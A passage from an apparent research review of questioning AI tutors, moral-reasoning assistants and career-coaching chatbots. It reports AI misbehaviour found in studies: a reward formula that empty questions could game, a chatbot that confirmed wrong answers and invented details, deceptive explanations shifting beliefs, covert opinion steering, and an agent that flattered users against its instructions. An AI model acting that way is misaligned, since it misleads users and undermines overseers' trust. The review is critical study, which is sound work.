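| Essay improved overall | 12 (40%) | 13 (41%) |
| Essay got worse overall | 0 | 3 (9%) |
| Logic of the argument improved | 5 (17%) | 11 (34%) |
| Student messages about ideas | 56% | 44% |
| Typical wait for a reply | 18.3 seconds | 4.1 seconds |

Students with MAIKE talked more about their ideas, but their essays improved no more often. The increase in talk is uncertain because it narrowly misses statistical significance once the researchers correct for testing several measures (p = 0.087). The logic scores lean the other way, although the numbers are small.

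Favero and colleagues put more weight on a pattern within the MAIKE group. Students who more often followed a discussion of ideas with a real change to the essay tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.49), while the control group showed little connection (−0.14). The pattern is reasonable to test in the next experiment, but it is weak evidence in this one because it was the clearest of 13 such comparisons and nobody assigned students to revise in that way.

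The experiment tests whether careful diagnosis produces better help than a decent prompt, and in a single session it apparently didn't. Both chatbots withheld answers, so the experiment doesn't compare asking questions with giving answers. The students also revised their essays with the chatbot open, so the experiment doesn't show which group would write better essays alone.

### Training a tutor with examples and rewards

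Training changes the model itself. Wang and colleagues trained HeuristicEdu, a tutor for children's science questions, in two stages, starting from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model reads example conversations and learns to make the tutor's words more probable. It does so by reducing this quantity:

loss = −Σ log P(next word | conversation so far).

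Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the tutor's questions in example conversations. If the model gives the next word of a question a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. Wang and colleagues used 797 conversations, rebuilding 395 from children's real exchanges on Dr. Curious and generating the rest. Fine-tuning treats every example as equally good and doesn't reward a better question than the one in the example.

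The second stage therefore scores the model's own replies:

reward = α × depth + β × engagement − γ × directness.

- Depth measures whether the reply calls for harder thinking than the child's message did. Another language model places both on Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of six levels: remembering (1), understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating (6). Depth is the reply's level minus the message's level, divided by 5.
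- Engagement runs from 0 to 1. A program looks for features that tended to precede a follow-up from real children, such as rhetorical questions, analogies, talk of extremes and openings that invite a guess.
- Directness is the share of the topic's key terms that the reply gives away. Terms the child has already used don't count. If a child asks why photosynthesis needs chlorophyll, the tutor can say "chlorophyll" without a penalty.

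In the full version, α and β were 0.4 and γ was 0.2.

Suppose a child asks why the sky is blue. One reply explains that air scatters short wavelengths of light more than long ones (Rayleigh scattering). Another, adapted from Wang and colleagues' examples, asks what colour the sky is at sunset and why it might change. The scores below are invented, but the formula is theirs.

| | Explanation | Question about sunset |
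|---|---|---|
| Level of message, then reply | 2, then 2 | 2, then 4 |
| Depth | 0 | 0.4 |
| Engagement | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Directness | 1 (reveals every key term) | 0 |

Explanation: 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.16

Question: 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0 = 0.48

#### From scores to a new model

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training models in mathematics, turns these scores into changes in the model. The model writes several replies to the same message, eight in this case, and the method compares them with one another. Each reply gets an "advantage":

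A = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation.

If seven of the eight replies explain and one asks about the sunset, the average reward is −0.08 and the standard deviation is about 0.212.

Question: (0.48 + 0.08) ÷ 0.212 ≈ 2.6

Each explanation: (−0.16 + 0.08) ÷ 0.212 ≈ −0.4

Training then makes the question much more likely and each explanation slightly less likely. More exactly, it adjusts the model to increase the average of this expression over the words in all eight replies:

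min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A) − 0.01 × drift.

Here ρ is a word's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability when the model wrote the reply. The "clip" function holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2, so making a good reply's words more than 20% likelier brings no further gain. Drift (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model has moved from a frozen copy of itself. Subtracting it helps keep the model's language normal as training raises its reward.

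GRPO can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows. If all eight replies were equally good explanations, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing, so fine-tuning comes first.

Dividing by the standard deviation also means that the size of the gap between rewards makes no difference in a group with only two levels of reward. Without the directness penalty, the explanation would earn 0.04 instead of −0.16, but the advantages would still be 2.6 and −0.4. The penalty matters in groups with more levels of reward, where it might, for example, give a good question that mentions wavelengths a lower reward than a dull one that doesn't.

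#### What the training achieved

Wang and colleagues tested the tutors on 30 new questions. A larger language model played the child for up to four rounds. The tutor succeeded if the child put the scientific idea into words and the tutor had not used any of the key terms.

| Tutor | Success | Leaked a key term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B, no Socratic prompt | 0% | 96.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Socratic prompt | 30.0% | 30.0% |
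| After fine-tuning | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| After GRPO with the full reward | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| After GRPO without the directness penalty | 63.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen-plus, Socratic prompt and restrictions on terms | 40.0% | 6.7% |

The best tutor was trained without a penalty for leaking the answer. Chance is a simpler explanation for this than the paper's, since the tutors trained with and without the penalty differ by six successes and three leaks out of 30. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged scientific words that would have made useful clues, and that it worked against the reward for engaging language. But a tutor that avoids scientific words should leak less, and the penalised tutor leaked more.

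They also tried nine other combinations of weights and scored each by its success rate minus half its leakage rate. Of these, every combination with a penalty of at least 0.2 and an engagement weight of at most 0.4 scored below zero. The full reward in the table has a penalty of 0.2 and an engagement weight of 0.4, yet it scored 0.32. The scores vary so much between similar settings that they, too, can't settle whether the penalty helps.

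The researchers also conclude that a bigger model cannot replace training, but they gave their large model no Socratic prompt, so the comparison is unfair. Prompting the small model reduced answer leaks from over 96% of first replies to 30% of whole conversations, a much bigger change than later training produced.

### Rewarding what the student can do next

HeuristicEdu's reward depends on how a reply looks and takes no account of what the child does with it. Cordillera's reward was the learning of real students. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, tried something in between. They also used GRPO to train a small model, as a maths tutor, but it talked with a simulated student through a whole conversation. The student then tried the problem several times, and the tutor earned

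reward = share of attempts solved − penalty for bad teaching.

The penalty applied if a judge, also a language model, found that the tutor had given away the answer or otherwise taught badly. It is essential because the simulated student can still refer to the conversation, and so can copy any answer the tutor gave. Suppose the student solves six of eight attempts after good hints, for a reward of 0.75, and all eight after reading the answer, for a reward of 1. Giving the answer then earns the tutor more, unless a penalty of, say, 0.5 cuts that reward to 0.5. The developer has to choose the size of the penalty, and when a tutor gives away fewer answers, the student also tends to solve fewer problems.

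This reward at least depends on something the student does. It would better reflect independent performance if the student had to solve a new problem without the conversation.

### Counting leaks

Developers often report answer leakage because it is easier to count than learning. In *SocraticRepair*, Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang (2026) trained a small model to help beginners repair faulty Python programs, using fine-tuning alone on 1,213 simulated conversations. The tutor works from a plan of what the student needs to understand. At each turn it judges whether the student is, for example, correct, confused or off topic, checks off any part of the plan the student has shown they understand, and asks its next question. Because students can fix a program by luck, the conversation ends only when the program passes its tests and the student has covered the whole plan.

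Kopytskyi and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, on 53 faulty programs. Each tutor taught three kinds of simulated student, which produced 159 conversations. Another language model scored the replies.

| | SocraticRepair | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that gave away the solution too early | 24 of 1,276 (1.88%) | 59 of 794 (7.43%) |
| Conversations with such a reply | 20 (12.6%) | 53 (33.3%) |
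| Average rounds per conversation | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Quality of questions (0 to 2) | 1.63 | 1.45 |
| Technical correctness (0 to 2) | 1.79 | 1.86 |

GPT-4o leaked the solution four times as often as SocraticRepair per reply and about 2.6 times as often per conversation. The figures differ because SocraticRepair's conversations were longer, which spread its leaks over more replies. The per-conversation comparison is fairer because a student needs to see the solution only once.

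Kopytskyi and colleagues credit the improvement to the tutor when it works from plans that GPT-4o wrote and a third model approved. When SocraticRepair wrote its own plans for the 53 programs, only 11 were technically sound. The small model had learned to ask about bugs but still needed a stronger model to identify them.

### Empty questions and simulated students

A tutor that replies "Interesting! What do you think?" to everything will never leak an answer, and rewards that judge a reply by its appearance can favour replies like this. Suppose HeuristicEdu answered the child with "Wow, the sky is the biggest thing you'll ever see! If it were a giant painting, what new colour would you invent for it?" A judge could well rate "invent" as creating, the top level, for a depth of (6 − 2) ÷ 5 = 0.8. The reply has an extreme, an analogy and an invitation to guess, so its engagement might be 0.9.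 It also contains no key terms.

Empty question: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0 = 0.68

The question about sunset earned 0.48, so GRPO would train the model towards the question about paint, although that question has nothing to do with why the sky is blue. Wang and colleagues don't report that HeuristicEdu asked irrelevant questions like this, and the replies they print are sensible. But nothing in the reward prevents such questions, and longer training would give the model more chances to learn to ask them.

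Testing whether the student makes progress should expose empty questions, provided the student is realistic. The students in these experiments are language models, partly because GRPO compares several replies to the same message. A real child can't have the same conversation eight times and forget it in between, but a language model can, at little cost.

The language model playing the child in HeuristicEdu's test could already explain why the sky is blue, so it might have produced the right idea after any friendly nudge, including the question about paint. A comparison with a tutor that only said "go on" would have shown how often the simulated child succeeded without real help. Wang and colleagues did compare the simulated children's messages with real children's and found a moderate similarity in meaning (0.45 on a scale where 1 is identical), which suggests that the simulated children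 stayed on the subject but doesn't show that they got stuck where real children do.

SocraticRepair's simulated students had a different weakness. After the first turn, a random draw decided whether each student reply would be correct, confused, off the subject and so on, whatever the tutor had just asked. The most receptive kind of student replied correctly in 40% of draws and incorrectly in 20%. A good question was therefore no more likely than a useless one to get a correct reply, so finishing a conversation is no evidence that the tutor taught well. The method does produce a varied set of messages on which to compare the tutors' replies, which is what Kopytskyi and colleagues mainly used it for.

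Simulated students also keep answering, unlike many of Khanmigo's users. If they never get bored, training doesn't penalize the tutor for asking too many questions.

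## Questioning assistants for moral and logical judgement

Some philosophers think moral decisions are a good use for an assistant that asks questions, because people would otherwise have to take its verdicts on trust. A tutor that helps a student repair a program can run the program to see whether the repair worked, but there is no similar test for the belief that it is wrong to eat animals or to inform on a friend.

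*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) presents an early version of this idea that later work often builds on. Lara and Deckers want AI to make people better at moral reasoning. They argue that a machine that decided for everyone would not do that, and would also keep morality as it was when the machine was designed. A machine built on the common opinions of the nineteenth century would have kept applying that century's views of slavery and of women.

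### Verdicts from values entered in advance

Lara and Deckers also reject a milder design, in which the machine works from the user's own values. In Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen's version, users choose and rank values from a list, and the system recommends the option that best fits the ranking. Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu would instead let users pick a ready-made adviser. Someone who wants to be a good Catholic but doesn't know which principle applies could consult one designed by Catholic experts.

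Suppose the person with the job offer ranks loyalty to friends above income, and the system advises them to stay. This is quick and respects what they said they cared about. Lara and Deckers object that the person can take the advice without understanding how it follows from the ranking, so they might decide no better than before if the machine stopped working. The person also has little reason to reconsider the ranking, even if they put loyalty first because it sounded admirable. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* adds that people's values often change and that they don't always recognise the values they hold, which is a problem for any list filled in beforehand.

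Some evidence suggests that people defer to moral advice too easily. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), 1,269 people read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The advice influenced their judgements whether or not it came with an argument, but it took no account of their values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested advisers that researchers had fitted to each participant's answers on a standard values questionnaire, which are closer to the kind Lara and Deckers reject.

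### What the Socratic assistant would ask

In Lara and Deckers's alternative, the user gives a first answer, the assistant tests it, and the user makes the final decision. The assistant would draw on databases, experts in ethics and argument, and sensors that monitor the user's body. For example, a user might say, "I shouldn't report my colleague for falsifying her expenses, because loyalty comes first." The invented questions below follow the six tasks Lara and Deckers set.

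| Task | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Check the facts | "How do you know she would lose her job?" |
| Clarify concepts | "What do you mean by loyalty?" |
| Test the logic | "Would you say the same about a colleague you disliked?" |
| Compare with ethical theories and common opinion | "Why might most people disagree with you?" |
| Warn about the user's condition | "You slept four hours. Could this wait until tomorrow?" |
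| Help carry out the decision | "Could you talk to her first?" |

Lara and Deckers's list of sample questions includes "Why?" and "What makes you think that?", but also "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?" The last one makes a claim in the form of a question. This can be appropriate, since someone who is wrong about a fact needs to hear it, but the assistant has to be right about the science.

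The assistant is also less neutral between ethical theories than it is meant to be. If a user defends one action because it makes people happy and another because it shows respect, whatever the effect on happiness, the assistant is supposed to ask for a higher principle that reconciles the two. Many philosophers think that happiness and respect both matter and that no formula ranks them. The assistant would treat their position as incomplete.

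Another difficulty comes from their argument against moral machines, which is that a computer lacks the emotional sensitivity to notice a new fact that matters morally. In their example, a man is about to boil some unknown animals that look like mussels when they begin to communicate with him. He might be moved to stop, whereas a computer would apply the rule for mussels. But an assistant with the same limitation wouldn't ask about the communication either. Today's language models can pick out such details in a description, whether or not they feel anything. This helps the Socratic assistant but also weakens the case against machines that advise.

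Lara and Deckers make a philosophical argument and report no experiment. An obvious experiment would have people use either an assistant that asks questions or one that gives answers, then compare how well they reason about new dilemmas without help. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites Sven Nyholm's view that AI can more easily help people act as if they were more intelligent than make them more intelligent. This could also apply to a questioning assistant, because people may come to rely on it for the questions.

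### Koralus on good advice at scale

Lara and Deckers worry about how advice affects one person's moral skills, while Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, worries about how it affects a society. He starts with "nudges", which change what people do without removing any of their options. For example, an employer may enrol everyone in a pension plan but let them opt out.

Koralus accepts that a nudge can be good for people and still leave them worse prepared for later changes. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could expect a salary-based pension and had little to decide, so taking what the employer offered was sensible. When pensions changed, the habit of accepting the employer's offer became a bad one. Default enrolment protects people who still have this habit but also keeps it going, and the next change may make the default a bad choice.

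AI could extend this to almost every decision. Koralus argues that science and markets work well because many people try different things and learn from the results. The more people see their choices through an adviser's model of the world, the fewer chances they have to discover where it is wrong. They also lose chances to discover what they value, which people do partly by making decisions. Personalised advice is also hard to criticise in public because no two people have seen the same advice.

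Koralus thinks questions can preserve people's autonomy because they can lead people to change their minds by their own standards. Suppose someone believes that knowledge is a true belief with a good justification. A philosopher asks them to imagine looking at a broken watch that shows noon when it happens to be noon. Do they know that it is noon? Most people say they don't, although their belief is true and looking at a watch is normally a good reason for it. They then revise their definition, and Koralus says the new view is theirs regardless of who thought of the question.

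Koralus calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for a question. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it after considering any of an appropriate range of questions. Someone ordering dinner on an app in a hurry might choose fish from a good restaurant nearby, and would make the same choice after an hour's thought. If the app displays a large sign showing what is most popular, they may order that for fear of missing out, but would not stand by the choice on reflection. Koralus wants AI to behave like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main questions and accepts that they may answer them differently.

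#### Do the premises hold?

The argument from scale assumes that many people will get advice from the same source, or from sources with the same blind spots. That risk is a reason to want many different assistants, whether they ask questions or give answers, because people who were all asked the same questions would also overlook the same things. Koralus seems to recognize this, since he calls for a marketplace of competing agents that users own and control.

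He also assumes that people who take advice learn less from experience. The experiments with students support this only in part. Students who collected finished answers often did worse later, but those who asked for explanations often did better. People who follow bad advice also live with the results, and can learn from them that the advice was bad.

To rebut the claim that nudges are inevitable, Koralus mentions research that found no evidence for their effect after adjusting for publication bias. If that research is right, nudges are also a smaller threat to autonomy than he fears, which weakens his argument. An AI that can reply may be far more persuasive than a nudge such as a default on a form, but evidence for that has to come from studies of conversation.

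The most doubtful step in the argument is from equilibrium to questions. A user might stand by a recommendation such as "Take the job, because you keep saying you want to run your own team" after any amount of questioning, while a question such as "Won't you be lonely there?" might produce a decision that the user soon regrets. Koralus agrees that phrasing something as a question is neither necessary nor sufficient, and warns that "the sophist can superficially resemble the philosopher". He requires the assistant to aim at the truth, but users can't easily tell from its questions whether it does.

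Somebody also has to decide which questions are appropriate. He admits that this can never be settled completely, and suggests that each assistant take its questions from the communities of truth-seekers its user wants to join. This works well if the user joins a community of careful scientists, but a user who mistakes a group of conspiracy theorists for truth-seekers would get the questions that group prefers.

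### Explanations turned into questions

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested a much narrower claim, that people judge arguments better when an AI system phrases its explanation as a question. They asked 204 people whether short arguments were logically valid, and compared their judgments with no feedback, with an explanation, and with a question made from the same sort of information.

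Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* reproduces one of the items, an argument that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill was repealed. The system asked whether the failure of one bill meant that other government actions would fail too. It might instead have explained that one bill is too little evidence for such a broad conclusion.

In MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, people recognised flawed arguments more often when an AI system asked them questions than when it gave explanations or no feedback. The questions also made them want more information before deciding. This is good evidence for asking questions, because the explanations were always correct and still helped less. People can read an explanation without thinking about it, whereas a question leaves them to work out the last step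 themselves.

The experiment tests only the last step, though, by comparing two ways of telling people about a flaw that has already been correctly identified. The system's question pointed straight at the flaw in each argument, much as Socrates drew the diagonal for the slave boy. The experiment doesn't test an assistant that has to find the flaw itself, or one that reports a flaw where there is none.

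The gain was in spotting flawed arguments, but people could also spot more of them by becoming more suspicious of all arguments. Suppose someone judges ten valid and ten flawed arguments, and questions lead them to reject two more of each. They catch two more flawed arguments but wrongly reject two more valid ones, so their total score stays the same. People also had the feedback while they judged, so the result doesn't show whether they would spot the next flawed argument without help.

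The item about the Equality Bill is also based on the false premise that the bill was repealed. It became the Equality Act 2010, which is still in force. This doesn't spoil the experiment, because participants had to judge only the logic. But a reader who worked carefully through the question would come away with a better understanding of the inference and a false belief about British law.

#### Later experiments

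Real assistants are sometimes wrong, and people are bad at noticing when they are. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found, in a study of 589 participants, that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. This doesn't show that questions are safe, since a deceptive system could also phrase its explanations as questions.

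In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) went beyond a single question and built LFTutor, a tutor that argues with the user. They first had GPT-4o simulate conversations between a teacher and a student who believed a bad argument. In 53% of the conversations the teacher never openly challenged the student, and in 60% it repeated what the student had said without adding anything.

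LFTutor looks for the weak part of each reply and chooses among four responses. If the student asks what is wrong, it explains the flaw. Otherwise it asks for missing evidence, then for the assumption linking the evidence to the claim, and refutes the argument if it is complete but still bad. In one example, a student thinks a politician is unfit for office because a friend of his was involved in scandals. The tutor asks for cases where the friend's actions harmed the politician's own work.

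Twenty people who tried LFTutor rated it above ordinary language models, but their ratings don't show whether they became better at spotting fallacies. The tutor also mixes questions with direct statements, and it is designed to hold its position when the student argues back. That suits a text with a known fallacy, but it would be a poor way to discuss whether to report a colleague.

### Questions as hidden persuasion

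The computer scientist Francesca Rossi, in *The Maieutic Machine*, supports questioning assistants but warns that they can steer people by what they ask, which assumptions they challenge and how long they keep asking. She thinks people may find this influence hard to recognise because questions seem less directive than statements.

Choosing when to stop is enough to steer a crowd, even if every question is fair. Suppose 100 users think they should report a colleague and 100 think they shouldn't, and any question has a 20% chance of changing a user's mind. An assistant accepts the first group's answer at once but asks the second group up to four questions, stopping if they change their minds. The number who still hold out is

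100 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 41.

Fifty-nine people have changed sides, so the split has gone from 100 to 100 to 159 to 41. If the assistant had questioned both groups equally, 59 people would have switched in each direction and the split would have stayed even. No user could detect this bias from their own conversation.

Lara and Deckers treat their assistant's persuasive power as an advantage. They expect people to trust it more than a human discussion partner, especially if its personality resembles theirs, and to feel prouder of a decision because it is "completely theirs". Someone who fears hidden persuasion would see the same trust and sense of ownership as a danger.

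#### What leading questions can do

The clearest evidence that an AI's questions can mislead people concerns memory. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Most then answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had come on foot. The rest, a control group, skipped the questions. Everyone then took a memory test, and again a week later.

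| Share of the five false details that people remembered | Straight after | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Questions on a form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Questions from a scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Questions from a chatbot that also confirmed the answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Asking the questions on a form was enough to double the rate of false memories. Asking them through a scripted chatbot instead made no clear difference. The last chatbot produced the most false memories, but it also told people that their wrong answers were correct and added invented details, which probably caused many of the extra false memories. The gap between the form group and the control group narrowed slightly over the week because the control group's memories got worse.

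These questions had false premises, which a well-designed moral assistant would try to avoid. But a question can also assume a moral judgement that the user hasn't made. If a user is considering whether to report a colleague, asking "How will you live with having betrayed her?" assumes that reporting her is a betrayal, which may be what the user is trying to decide.

An assistant may also steer people without anyone intending it. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The study analysed 616 people, including a control group who only recorded their views. Some chatbots were instructed to hold one position or the other, but the one with no assigned position also moved opinions in a pro-feminist direction. Truax had similarly found that Rogers favoured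 some of his client's remarks, apparently without meaning to.

The chatbots also flattered almost everyone. The flattery affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how much their opinions changed, so a user's satisfaction doesn't show whether an assistant has influenced them. Frantzi and colleagues classified questions that presuppose a premise as one of six rhetorical techniques. The chatbots could also give evidence and reframe what people said, so the experiment can't show how much of the change in opinion came from questions.

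#### Answering against the asker

Defenders of questioning can reply that an open question lets the user disagree. If an assistant that would have advised against the job asks, "What would you miss most?", the user may say, "Not much. My closest friends moved there last year." The user has corrected the assistant's understanding of their life without having to contradict the assistant. Koralus's tutor relies on the same freedom to disagree when the student ends up with a different view.

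In one way, a recommendation is easier to reject than a question, because users know what they are rejecting. People discount a car salesman's praise because they know he wants to sell the car. Koralus notes that a novice may have no idea what their tutor thinks. He counts this in the tutor's favour, since the novice can't simply copy the tutor's opinion, but the novice also can't allow for the tutor's bias. Open questions therefore protect people who defer too readily, but leave people who would have been suspicious of a recommendation somewhat less able to allow for bias.

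A fairly simple experiment could show how much an assistant's choice of questions steers its users. Researchers could give two assistants opposite opinions on a moral dilemma, let them ask only open questions, and see whether their users end up with different views. Frantzi and colleagues ran a similar study, but their chatbots were free to argue.

Designers could also make the steering easier to see. Rossi suggests that an assistant should offer other ways of framing the issue and let users end the questioning at any time. *AI Moral Enhancement* (Volkman and Gabriels, 2023) proposes several AI interlocutors instead of one. If one asked about loyalty to the colleague and another about the people who pay for her false expenses, the user could see that each set of questions reflects a point of view. The conversation would take longer, though, and the teachers supervising LearnLM found that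 students often lost patience even with one questioner.

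## Chatbots that coach people through career decisions

A career coach helps someone choose goals and plan how to reach them, largely by asking questions. Chatbots that coach people about work are easier to test in trials than those that help with moral questions, where nobody can check a conclusion against what happens next, because people who set career goals can at least report later whether they met them.

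Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy*, compared human coaches with Vici, a scripted chatbot. Vici asked business students how important and realistic their goals were, got them to commit to actions, and later asked about their progress. The students rated how fully they had reached each goal and how hard it was, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a score. After ten months, the average score was 41.2 with a human coach and 41.1 with Vici, while the two control groups scored 37.7 and 35.0.

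The tie is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from two separate trials, one begun in 2017 and the other in 2019. Only 75 of the 134 students assigned to Vici completed every survey, compared with 94 of the 105 assigned to a human coach, and those who stayed were probably more motivated. *A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot* (de Haan, Terblanche and Nowack, 2026) compared human and chatbot coaching directly in a trial of 114 managers. After a month, managers with a human coach rated their success on their first goal at 65% on average, against 55% for those with a partly scripted chatbot and 50% for those on a waiting list. Only the human coaches did clearly better than no coaching. Twelve of the 37 managers assigned to the chatbot never took it up.

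None of these trials included a group that simply got advice, so they can't show whether a coach should ask or tell.

### A conversation or a form

Serena Soh and colleagues tested whether it matters if the questions come from a chatbot or a form. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027), a conference paper released in September 2026, describes the trial and analyses its conversations.

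Soh and colleagues randomly assigned young adults to complete a four-day programme of career reflection either in conversation with an agent built on GPT-4o or by typing answers to nearly identical questions in an online form. On the first day, participants chose the career goal that best fitted their interests, values and skills. On the second, they picked an obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it, and on the third they turned the strategy into three steps with dates. On the last day, they imagined their future selves and the people who would support them.

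The trial ran first with 165 students and then with a national US sample of 277 people, of whom 224 finished. In daily surveys, the programme appeared to help in both formats. The formats differed reliably only in the national sample, where people who had talked to the agent ended up less settled than those who had used the other format.

| Measure | Agent compared with form |
|---|---|
| Exploring one's plans in depth | −0.08 |
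| Identifying with one's commitments | −0.07 |
| Making career commitments | −0.07 |
| Making commitments in general | −0.05 |
| Sense of purpose and meaning | −0.08 |
| Career doubt | +0.04 |
| Career flexibility | +0.06 |
| Exploring a broad range of careers, one month later | +0.13 |

These figures are standardised regression coefficients. A coefficient of 0.08 means the groups differed by between 0.08 and 0.16 SD, depending on how the researchers coded them. The effects are therefore small, and the effect on doubt is the smallest. Soh and colleagues also had not said in advance that they would test doubt as an outcome.

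Both groups answered questions, so the trial tested what a conversation adds to the questions, not whether questions work better than advice. The conversation didn't seem to help people commit. The two groups also wrote about the same amount, roughly 1,430 words each. Since a form costs almost nothing to run, a developer would need some other reason to build the agent.

A second trial had more favorable results for chatbots. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 British and American workers to set three goals with a chatbot called Leon, with written questions on the same topics, or with no support. Two weeks later, the 323 people in the analysis rated their progress from 1 to 7. The averages were 3.45 with Leon, 3.34 with the written questions and 3.02 with no support. People who used Leon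 reported clearly more progress than those with no support (by 0.33 SD), but the difference between Leon and the written questions could easily be due to chance.

That comparison may be slightly unfair to Leon. The written version required at least 20 minutes, and 53 people gave up during the first session, which probably left a more persistent group. Leon's users also wrote much more specific goals, scoring 2.0 out of 4 for having a deadline and a measurable result, against 0.9 with the written questions. They also felt more accountable for reaching their goals (by 0.43 SD), which Schimpf and colleagues think is the main thing a conversation adds. But they felt no more ownership of those goals, as all three groups scored about the same on a measure of whether people pursued their goals because they wanted to or because they felt they had to.

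People's commitment to their goals didn't differ between the groups either, so this trial didn't replicate the loss of commitment that Soh and colleagues found. *AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning* (Wen and Ma, 2026), a smaller study of 111 Chinese students, reports that an AI guide made people clearer about their values and increased their sense of agency, while written prompts improved their reasoning more. Together, the three studies don't favour either format.

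### Reading 17,930 messages

Soh and colleagues suggested that people who write alone feel more ownership of their conclusions than people who answer to an agent. Other possible explanations are that the agent ignored its instructions, flattered people so much that they stopped thinking hard, or kept them exploring when they would otherwise have settled. To find out, Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 messages in the 185 people's conversations with the agent.

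For each of the agent's messages, the researchers recorded which of nine moves it contained, such as an open question, praise, advice, a challenge or a demand for a decision. Most messages contained two or three. For each participant message, they recorded what the person was doing, such as exploring or committing, and rated how certain the wording was, from 1 (for example, "Maybe something with art, I really don't know") to 5 (a plain statement of intent).

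Two people first coded the same 200 messages separately. To measure how well they agreed, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (share agreed − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance).

Kappa was at least 0.65 on ten of the twelve measures, which is good. On challenges it was only 0.34, even though the coders agreed about 93% of the time. Challenges were so rare that two people who hardly ever recorded one would agree on about 89.4% of messages by chance:

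(0.93 − 0.894) ÷ (1 − 0.894) ≈ 0.34.

The researchers then tested several language models on the messages where both people agreed. They used two of the models to label the whole collection, one for most measures and a more capable one for challenges and insights.

The agent's instructions for the national sample included easily checked rules about length and endings, as well as rules about manner that are harder to check.

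| Instruction | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Complied in 72% of replies |
| Close with a set ending | Complied in 98% of sessions |
| Don't be overly agreeable or validate everything automatically | Praised or reassured people in 52% of replies |
| Ask gently challenging questions | Raised a doubt of its own in 1.2% of replies |

More than half of the participants finished all four days without being challenged by the agent. The students' version of the agent had no instruction to challenge, and its challenge rate was almost the same (1.1%). The instruction therefore seems to have had no effect, although the two samples also differed in other ways.

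The case that the agent broke the rule on flattery is a little weaker, because about 40% of the praise was a brief opener such as "Great", and the rule against being "overly" agreeable sets no threshold. Better evidence is that the agent praised people at nearly the same rate whether they were exploring, describing a bad day or typing a few words, which is close to praising them "automatically".

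Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that someone could check from the transcript, but it did not always follow even those. The students' version was told to ask one question at a time but asked for several answers at once in 39% of its messages. They advise writing rules that can be checked by counting, such as "at most one praising phrase per reply", because someone will then notice when the agent breaks them. To challenge users, they suggest giving a second model the single job of raising one counterpoint per session.

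Flattery was not linked to how people fared. People who got more praise seemed to end up with more doubt, but this was because doubtful people attracted more praise from the agent. The link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for people's initial doubt. Everyone got praise in at least a quarter of the agent's messages, so the data can't show what would have happened without any.

### Asking again

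The agent's script required people to settle on a goal, an obstacle, a strategy and a set of steps, so it often asked them to choose, about ten times per person in the national sample. In one exchange about finding a better-paid job, the agent asked whether seeking advice or applying widely would work better. The participant said a combination of both. The agent replied that this made sense and asked which one they would realistically try first. The participant guessed they would start by asking for advice, "maybe next week".

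People responded to about 15% of these demands (175 times) without making a decision, and the agent almost always asked again. Just over half of them then committed to something, but in less certain wording than usual (3.8 for certainty, compared with 4.3 for other commitments). About one in nine of these exchanges ended with the person describing obstacles or frustration. The form had asked for the same decisions only once and accepted whatever people typed.

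People who faced more demands to decide had more doubts about their careers at the end, even after adjustment for their initial doubt, age and gender. Someone who faced one standard deviation more demands than average tended to score 0.25 standard deviations higher on doubt. The researchers tested 32 links between the agent's or participants' behaviour and final outcomes, and only this one remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

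The link between the agent's demands and later doubt is still only an association. The agent asked again when people couldn't choose, so indecisive people received more demands, and they might have ended up doubtful anyway. Adjusting for initial doubt removes only part of this problem, because someone can start the week confident and discover on the second day that neither option appeals to them.

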